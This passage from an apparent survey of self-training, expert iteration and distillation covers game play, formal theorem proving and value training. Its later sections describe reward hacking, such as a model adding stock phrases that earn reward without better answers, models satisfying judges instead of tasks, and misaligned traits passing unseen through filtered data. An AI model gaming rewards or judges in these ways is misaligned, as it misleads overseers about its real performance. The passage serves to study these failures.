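Chen and colleagues built a stronger teacher out of the student itself. Their method, MoEvolve, applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. The model uses only a few of them for each token, such as 8 of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, to save compute. The method has four steps:

1. Copy the model and have the copy use many more experts for each token, up to all of them. This usually makes it worse at first, because the experts never learned to work in such large groups.
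2. Use on-policy distillation with the original as teacher until the expanded copy works about as well as the original.
3. Train the expanded copy by reinforcement learning with an answer key or unit tests.
4. Reverse the roles, so that the expanded copy teaches the original with reward extrapolation at λ = 1.25.

Chen and colleagues call this bidirectional distillation because each version teaches the other in turn. The final student uses as few experts as before and needs no more compute to run. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics.

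| Model | Original | Reinforcement learning alone | Expanded teacher | Student, plain distillation | Student, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 13.6% | 16.2% | 17.3% | 16.1% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 32.5% | 34.9% | 35.3% | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1% | 55.2% | 57.2% | 56.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.6% | 53.3% | 59.7% | 57.5% | 59.8% |

All four students scored higher than their teachers, although the last did so by only 0.1 points. On programming, three of the four scored 1.0 to 1.7 points higher, and the Qwen3 student scored 0.4 points lower. The students' scores have standard errors of 0.1 to 0.2 points over three random seeds. If the teachers' scores are about as precise, a lead like 36.2% to 35.3% is larger than the variation between seeds. But these errors don't account for the choice of problems, and the researchers tested the statistical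 significance of the students' lead over reinforcement learning, not over their teachers.

With plain distillation, all four students scored below the same teachers on mathematics, so extrapolation is what allowed them to surpass those teachers. But extrapolation alone wasn't enough to beat reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues replaced the expanded teacher with one that used the normal number of experts and had also trained by reinforcement learning, the students trained with extrapolation scored 16.3%, 33.9%, 55.7% and 53.1%, on average no better than the models in the table that trained by reinforcement learning alone.

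Most of the improvement over those models therefore came from the expanded teacher, which did more computation per token. Every method had the same total training time, up to 48 hours for the largest model, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The method needs an answer key for its third step, and Chen and colleagues have not tested it on open-ended writing or on models much larger than these.

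## Long-running systems in games and formal proof

Developers can use the results a model produces with extra computation to train a version that needs less. Expert iteration began with this idea in board games, where the extra computation was a search through possible moves. In games and formal proof, software can check every result exactly, and developers have run this training loop on a far larger scale than the few rounds typical of language-model experiments.

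### Search as the demonstrator

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. A neural network, the apprentice, gives every possible move a probability. A tree search, the expert, simulates 10,000 continuations from a position and plays the move it has explored most. The search is much slower than the network but plays better. Each round has four steps:

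1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, and its preferences among the moves become the demonstration.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate those preferences.
4. The new apprentice guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger.

The guidance in step four is a bonus that the search adds to each move's score:

w · π(a | s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

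Here π(a | s) is the apprentice's probability for move a in position s, n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and w is 100. A move with a probability of 50% gets a bonus of 50 before its first trial and 0.5 after 99 trials. The apprentice's probabilities therefore determine which moves the search tries first, and the results of the simulated games gradually outweigh them.

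In one experiment, Anthony and colleagues separated the effect of imitation from that of search. They first trained an apprentice to imitate a plain search, which had no network guiding it. The apprentice won 87 of 162 games against that search, so imitation alone made it about as strong as its demonstrator. When the apprentice guided the search, the two together won 97% of games against the plain search. The network halved the search's speed, but doubling the number of simulations in a plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

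Within a round, the expert's strength limits what the apprentice can learn. That limit rises in the next round because the expert also improves, and later apprentices comfortably outplayed experts from earlier in training. The final program, which used no human games, won 75% of games against MoHex 1.0 with equal numbers of simulations, and 59% when MoHex had ten times as many. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009, though Anthony and colleagues couldn't obtain the newest and strongest versions.

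### Past human play in Go

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, developed the same method independently. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as the Hex program. Its network produces move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win, and training minimises

L = (z − v)² − Σ π_search(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

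where z is the game's result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the last term discourages large parameters. The middle term is the loss of supervised fine-tuning, except that the search's probabilities for all moves replace a demonstrator's single choice.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and 29 million games, then won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a player 200 points ahead wins about 75% of games.

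| Program | Trained on human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. This is close to a direct test of whether imitating humans limits playing strength, and the result suggests that it does. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that professionals hadn't known.

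Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the result to the program learning from the strongest player in the world, itself. But that superhuman player was the network and the search together. The last row of the table shows that, without search, the network was more than 2,000 points weaker than the full program and slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion. Imitation had transferred only part of the search's skill to the network.

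### What plain sampling lacks

A search can recommend a move that the network would almost never choose, while rejection sampling can only pick the best of what a model already writes. In the Hex program, the search tries every legal move from the current position at least once, and AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's probabilities so that unlikely moves may also be tried. The search also supplies a demonstration for every position, whereas a filter on final results would throw away every move by the loser.

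When a program plays a game against a copy of itself, the rules determine who wins, so a fluent but mistaken argument can't count as a success. The opponent is also always about as strong as the learner, so the game gets harder as the learner improves and one side still wins, whereas a fixed set of word problems becomes too easy or stays too hard.

The ferry problem has no opponent, and a model working on it can't simulate thousands of continuations and score each by a fixed rule. Formal proof is closer to a game. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a proof consists of commands called tactics, and the software shows what remains to be proved after each one. A program can therefore search through tactics as it would through moves in a game.

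### A curriculum in place of an opponent

Formal proof has no opponent, so a prover cannot use self-play to work up to statements far beyond its ability. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that self-play helps mainly by supplying problems at the right level, and that a large set of statements of varied difficulty could replace it. These statements need no proofs, so they take much less work to write than demonstrations.

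In each round, a model with 774 million parameters searched for proofs of every statement. Polu and colleagues then retrained the base model on the successful proofs from all rounds so far, along with human proofs from Lean's main library. About 25,000 of the statements came from this library and already had human proofs, but the model's own proofs still helped. Over eight rounds, its success rate on new library statements rose from 56.3% to 62.6% with one attempt each, and by the end it had written more than 90% of its training data. They estimated that using the same computation only for extra search would have worked less well than expert iteration.

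For a cleaner test, they generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty and wrote proofs for 100 other easy ones. Expert iteration eventually proved only six of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, but the same search without retraining proved none, however many attempts it made. The model had seen no proofs at that level, so it must have built on what it learned from easier ones, as later theory of easy-to-hard progress describes.

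The researchers also wrote 327 statements in the style of school competitions, and the model proved 100 of them. The next table gives success rates on the test half of miniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean.

| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| After, library statements only | 27.2% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| After, all statements | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

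The fully trained model solved more problems with eight attempts than the starting model did with 64, so training did more than make occasional successes more frequent. With 64 attempts each, the trained model led by only seven problems on this half of the benchmark, though by twice as many on the other half. Polu and colleagues judged their models still very far from the brightest students, because the models could rarely chain more than two or three difficult steps.

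### AlphaProof and its rivals

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is a much larger version of this loop. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter network on about 300,000 steps from human proofs. A language model then translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million Lean statements. The translations were often wrong; on a sample of 50 olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt succeeded only 60% of the time. But AlphaProof can still train on a mistranslated statement by trying to prove or disprove it.

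AlphaProof uses tree search to attempt these statements, favouring those it has solved on some recent attempts but not all. It discards failed attempts and trains the part of the network that proposes tactics to imitate the successful proofs and disproofs, with 10% human proofs mixed in. The network therefore learns to write proofs by filtered imitation, although the paper's title refers to reinforcement learning. A second output estimates how many steps remain, which helps direct the search.

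Other strong provers of 2025 used reinforcement learning in the narrower sense. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes Seed-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 as trained this way, and the reports on Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 have "reinforcement learning" in their titles. Hubert and colleagues compared AlphaProof with Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips. The olympiad problems exclude geometry.

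| System | Computing time per problem | miniF2F | Past olympiad problems | Putnam (university contest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | – | 80.7% | – | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | – | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, extra training on each problem | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

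These scores show that filtered imitation can produce a very strong prover when it has search, an exact checker and millions of statements. They don't show that it is the better method, because AlphaProof's main training alone took about 80,000 TPU-days, the systems differ in size and data, and AlphaProof's miniF2F scores come from a corrected version of the benchmark.

In the last row, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of a single hard problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on this curriculum before trying the original again. This uses 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour search, and more search alone might have achieved much of the gain. Going from two minutes to 12 hours of search added about 11 points on the two harder benchmarks. If that trend had continued, 1,000 times as much search would have added another 12 or 13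 points, compared with the 15 and 17 that AlphaProof gained from the extra training.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together the two scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution, far longer than contestants get. People translated the problems into Lean, and another language model generated candidate answers for problems that required one.

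### One loop in detail

A filter that tests only for correctness puts no limit on length. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of one 2025 olympiad problem has 4,357 lines, about 16 times as many characters as the same argument in ordinary language. ProofOptimizer is a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to shorten such proofs without any human examples. It started with 145,000 proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, and each round of expert iteration worked as follows:

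1. The model writes four simplified versions of every proof.
2. Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the shortest valid proof becomes the candidate. If no version is shorter, the original stays.
3. If the candidate is at most 80% as long as the original, the pair becomes a demonstration, with the long proof as the prompt and the short one as the response.
4. The current model trains on these pairs, and the candidates become the starting proofs for the next round.

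Suppose a proof has 100 tokens and the model writes four versions with 90, 75, 70 and 50 tokens, but the shortest is invalid. The model trains on rewriting the 100-token proof as the 70-token one. If the next round finds a valid proof with 55 tokens, the model trains on rewriting both the 70-token and the 100-token proofs as that one. Going from 100 tokens to 55 is a larger simplification than the model made in either round, so combining rounds produces better demonstrations than any single response.

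The table shows the average reduction in length, counting an invalid attempt as no reduction.

| Model | miniF2F, one sample | miniF2F, best of 32 | Putnam, one sample | Putnam, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Round one | 33.4% | 67.0% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Round two | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Round three | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
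| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Expert iteration improved both the typical response and the best of 32, though on miniF2F its gains shrank quickly. Reinforcement learning improved single responses much more. But on the Putnam proofs, it lowered the best of 32 below its level after two rounds of expert iteration, the same narrowing seen in pass@k tests. Even after three rounds of expert iteration, a single response from the trained model shortened a miniF2F proof by less than the best of 32 from the untrained model, so much of the improvement could have come from making good responses more frequent.

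Repeatedly applying the trained model to its own shortest proof shortened proofs more than any of these versions did in one step. Eight rounds, with 64 samples per proof in the first six and 1,024 in the last two, reduced proof length by an average of 88% on miniF2F and 57% on Putnam. Gu and colleagues also found that a model trained on shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals.

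### When part of the check is a judgement

Lean can check that a proof matches its formal statement, but not that the statement matches what someone had in mind. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications, which are formal statements of what a computer program should do, along with programs that satisfy them. Their filter requires the Lean file to compile and pass a set of test cases, and then language models judge whether the specification is faithful to the problem. In each round of expert iteration, a 27-billion-parameter model attempted a set of tasks and could use the filter's feedback to repair its work.

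| Round | Repairs allowed per attempt | Attempts | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 5,239 | 2,268 | 43% |
| Two | 8 | 3,778 | 1,248 | 33% |
| Three | 16 | 3,208 | 1,444 | 45% |

The rise from 33% to 45% doesn't show that the model improved, because the problems changed and the number of repairs doubled. Repairs mattered a great deal, since only 685 of the 2,268 accepted attempts in the first round had passed without one. A better sign of progress is the share of test problems for which the model wrote an acceptable specification within four attempts. It rose from 31% to 39% when the researchers added the first round's demonstrations, and to 47% after they added new problems and two more rounds. About two thirds of the final demonstrations came from an earlier process that relied on stronger models, so this wasn't pure self-training.

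Wang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning. The result differs from the usual pass@k crossing. The model solved 88% of the test problems with eight attempts each, while its predecessor solved 86% with 256. When both had 256 attempts, the new model solved 33 of the 300 problems that its predecessor did not, and missed one that its predecessor solved. The reward gave partial credit, for example to a specification that compiled but failed a test, so the model could learn from many problems on which every attempt failed. Some of the gain might come from learning to satisfy the language-model judges, but reviewers confirmed 90 of 100 accepted specifications, and the model also did well on a separate benchmark with reference specifications.

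Specialising the model by fine-tuning it on the demonstrations cut its accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 84% to 31%, and reinforcement learning brought it back only to 69%.

### The proofs of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

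In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

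Nobody could have written a demonstration of how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the result shows ability beyond existing demonstrations. It doesn't show which training method produced that ability, since a Lean file looks the same whether the model learned from filtered samples, a teacher or reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show what the model could have done alone, because Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Computation spent on the problem itself may have mattered as much as training, as it did for AlphaGo Zero.

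## Experiments on instructions and values, where no answer key exists

No program can check whether an assistant turned down a dangerous request politely or kept a letter both warm and brief, the way Lean can check a proof. People disagree about such things, and many different responses can be good. Developers still need a rule for deciding which demonstrations to keep. They can write down a standard and have a model apply it, accept whatever a trusted teacher writes, or treat agreement among several answers as a sign that they are right. None of these rules tests correctness directly, so a model can learn to satisfy the rule without getting better at the task.

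### Revising a response to fit a principle

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness. People supplied 16 principles and a few worked examples. The supervised stage begins with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which often goes along with harmful requests:

1. The assistant answers a prompt that someone designed to provoke a harmful response. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app.
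2. An instruction based on a randomly chosen principle asks the assistant to identify what was harmful in its answer. It replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer. The new version advises against the idea.
4. The critique and rewrite repeat, with a new principle each time, until there are four revisions.
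5. A pretrained model trains on the original prompts paired with the revisions. The critiques drop out, and ordinary helpful responses go in so that the model stays useful.

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 harmful prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest. Every revision became a demonstration, without the usual filtering. The method therefore relies on the assistant being better at spotting harm when asked to look for it than at avoiding harm unprompted.

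Crowdworkers who compared the models found the trained model less harmful, but also less helpful, than the helpful-only assistant that had written its demonstrations. The trained model did not, however, surpass the responses that assistant wrote when told to revise, and it was still more harmful than a model trained on human labels for harm. Crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's method to human labels only after a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model compared pairs of responses.

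Bai and colleagues found that many of the model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, even when the revision was an improvement. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique made no noticeable difference. A good revision is therefore weak evidence of a sound critique, just as a right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

### Reasoning over a written policy

The final model in Constitutional AI never trains on the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of a policy and how to reason about it:

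1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, the model also gets the relevant part of OpenAI's policy. It writes a reasoning trace that refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. A judge model that can read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining traces and answers.
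5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same judge supplying part of the reward.

The model has to recall the policy because its prompt doesn't include it. Self-distillation similarly teaches a student to act as if its prompt contained a worked solution. In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple cipher, for payment methods that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message in its reasoning trace, finds that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses.

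OpenAI reported in December 2024 that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and more willing to answer harmless ones. It also compared o1 favourably with the then-leading models from Anthropic and Google. All of these models are now out of date. The comparison also didn't isolate the method's effect. Unlike the other models, o1 reasoned at length before answering, which might have made it safer under any training method. Reinforcement learning also contributed an unknown share of the improvement. Because the same judge filters the demonstrations and sets the reward, an error it makes consistently gets through both stages.

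Researchers have since built smaller versions. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge and ends up with 500 demonstrations. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a model writes its own safety demonstrations and a separate safety classifier filters them. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way was safer than one trained with GRPO. But the paper notes that the classifier limits the quality of the result, and that the method assumes the model has already had some safety training. A base model without that training might not be able to write safe demonstrations.

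### Imitating a chatbot's style

A developer can also skip the filter and copy a model that already behaves well. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups trained small open models on its responses, and some reported that the copies were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using GPT-2 and two LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their main dataset held up to 150 million tokens, largely from conversations users posted online.

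About 70 crowdworkers compared responses without knowing which model had written them. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests with answer keys, training on the broad dataset never improved the base model's scores and sometimes lowered them. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

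| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 similar questions, written and answered by ChatGPT | 22% | 27% |

The benchmark counts only exact matches, so a model that had learned to answer in full, chatty sentences could lose points for correct answers. The drop in the second row may exaggerate the loss of knowledge, and some of the gain in the last row may come from learning to answer briefly. Even so, the 13-billion-parameter model closed nearly two thirds of its gap to ChatGPT with a small set of relevant examples, while the much larger general set didn't help.

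The crowdworkers were apparently responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, the best-trained imitator 81%, and a second response from ChatGPT 83%. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the untrained model to 98% for the imitator, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, the imitator explains the difference between two learning algorithms in a well-organised list, but the explanation is completely wrong.

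Replacing the crowdworkers with GPT-4 gave the same trends, so a model used as a judge can be misled in the same way. Copying style can still be worthwhile, and it is much of the task when the aim is a particular tone or way of refusing. For example, the imitation models became less toxic because they learned to decline certain requests, as ChatGPT does.

### What reasoning traces changed

DeepSeek-AI's students and s1 improved on mathematics tests with answer keys, so their gains didn't depend on raters' impressions. Unlike the ChatGPT conversations, their demonstrations showed the working as well as the answer, and most came from difficult problems in a few subjects. The students' base models were also much stronger than LLaMA, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

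Gudibande and colleagues' results suggest that concentrating on a few subjects was important, since their narrow dataset worked and their broad one didn't. They also argued that imitation adds little knowledge and mostly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining. The success of s1's small dataset supports this. But DeepSeek-R1's traces improved medical accuracy more than self-training did, so a teacher can probably supply some knowledge if the demonstrations cover the subject.

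The reasoning students also copied a style, but that style included checking earlier steps. Checking a step can change the answer, while formatting a mistaken explanation as a list can't correct it.

### Agreement as a filter

Majority voting replaces the answer key with the model's own most common answer over many attempts at a question. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the model chooses the right one 60% of the time. A vote among 11 independent attempts is right 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. If the model chooses the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote among 11 is right 25% of the time and the vote among 101 is right 2% of the time. On the ferry problem, the vote would choose 175.

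Training on majority answers can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it worse on some questions. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly on 60% of attempts. On the other 40, it is right on 20% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer on 50%. Its overall accuracy is 44%. Training it to give the majority answer every time raises this to 60%, but it now never solves the other 40 questions. Since all its attempts at a question now agree, further voting can't change its answers.

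Models that make different mistakes may do better together. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer each question in turn, each reading the earlier responses. The last response served as the reference. Each of the other models then trained on its own response with a weight of

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(r/3)), where r = log p(reference | question, own response) − log p(reference | question)

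The number r measures how much a model's own response helps it predict the reference. The weight is 0.27 when r is 3 and 0.73 when r is −3. Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the improvement levelled off over repeated passes through the data.

Feng and colleagues say the weights correct the responses that fit the group's answer least. But the loss makes a model's own response more likely, so it isn't obvious how a larger weight would correct a bad response. Part of the gain may come from the reference responses, since the model that writes one also trains on it, and the models take turns going last.

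### The model as its own judge

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared self-judgement directly with an answer key on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. Ben can't be a knight, because Ann would then be a knight who had lied. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

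The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each solution several times. A solution counted as good if enough verdicts were "correct" and bad if enough were "incorrect". Solutions with mixed verdicts were discarded. Training then raised the probability of good solutions relative to bad ones, so the model also learned from the bad solutions rather than only imitating the good ones. In a more elaborate version, the model revised a rejected solution and, if it accepted the revision, trained on the pair.

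The researchers trained three Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

| Model | Before | Own verdicts | Own verdicts, with revision | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The second column of results shows the best result from four settings for how many verdicts had to agree. The 1-billion-parameter model's gain of 0.6 points is doubtful, because the other three settings lowered its accuracy to between 5.6% and 6.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model improved under every setting. Its best relative gain was about 31%, which was 62% of the benefit of an answer key. With revision, the largest model got 87% of that benefit. The smallest model often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when it revised them. A model evidently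 has to be fairly good at a task before its own verdicts are useful.

Later rounds brought smaller gains than the first, as they do when answer keys are available. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% after a second round and 44.1% after a third when each round used its best setting. When the setting was held constant, the score fell from 43.3% to 42.5% in the third round. The model's chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed after self-training, which suggests that the training mainly helped it solve more reliably the puzzles it could already solve.

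Qi and colleagues also trained the model on easy puzzles and then on puzzles with four or five people, using either filter at each stage. The table gives the best result for each combination.

| Filter for easy puzzles | Filter for harder puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdicts | Own verdicts | 44.8% |
| Answer key | Own verdicts | 48.0% |
| Own verdicts | Answer key | 53.3% |
| Answer key | Answer key | 53.3% |

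When the second stage used an answer key, the model's own verdicts worked as well as a key in the first stage. Using the key in the first stage and the model's verdicts in the second did much worse. This fits the earlier calculation that a filter's mistakes do the most damage where the model seldom succeeds, and it suggests that a developer who can check only some problems should check the harder ones.

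Self-judgement helped less on more varied material. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts, including proofs and science questions that no program could check. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but didn't rise on GSM8K. The gains tapered off when they doubled the number of questions. They suspect that the model couldn't reliably tell a plausible argument from a correct one, but the change of subject could also explain the weaker results.

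Continued training can also undo early gains. If the reward is agreement, a model can earn a perfect score by giving the same answer to every question. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work on model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on generated data. Bai and colleagues observed milder deterioration in their reinforcement-learning stage, where the reward came partly from a model's comparisons. Their assistant first became less harmful, but with too much training it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. The phrases presumably earned a high reward without improving the answers.

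Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that a model's critique of its own work is circular. The critique fails when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and it can't identify a fact that the model never learned. Using several models to criticise one another helps only if they really differ.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filters generally assume that a bad influence from a teacher would be visible in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a case in which it wasn't and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

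1. A model acts as the teacher, with a prompt that tells it to love cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on the rest, without the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" far more often than before.

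The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher differs from that starting point by a small change δ, and let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

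δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or not at all, whether the input concerns cats or numbers. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs respond differently and the guarantee disappears. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the argument covers only one step and doesn't guarantee the same result over a whole training run.

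According to a summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the signal that carries the trait in the data sits mostly at a few positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers, and hiding those positions from training removes most of the effect. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, which would explain why the effect rarely passes between them.

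Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model instead of all its parameters. The effect was strongest when the addition was moderately sized and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the standard system prompt from its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the 9% before training.

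Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained whole models, and between models with different starting parameters. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. For one family of small models, the table shows how many students chose the animal more often than every control did, and the typical increase among those students.

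| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The last column leaves out students that showed no clear effect, so it overstates the usual effect between unrelated models. These models had only 160 million parameters, and the longer training that strengthened the effect also made them worse at predicting ordinary text.

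The number format also limits what can pass between models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects. Ordinary conversation may hint at a preference in ways that a filter for explicit mentions would miss.

Tang and colleagues also found the effect in on-policy distillation, even though the teacher writes none of the training text. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. The probabilities for animal words carried much of the preference even though the text mentioned no animals. Removing those words from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model.

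For values, the main concern is a teacher with harmful traits, rather than harmless ones such as a fondness for cats. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) studies misaligned teachers and concludes that the teacher determines the direction of the change in the student, while the data determines its size. The effect is strongest when the teacher is derived from the student's own base model, as it is in both expert iteration and self-distillation. A developer can't be sure that a demonstration is harmless just by reading it.

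### A test for political censorship

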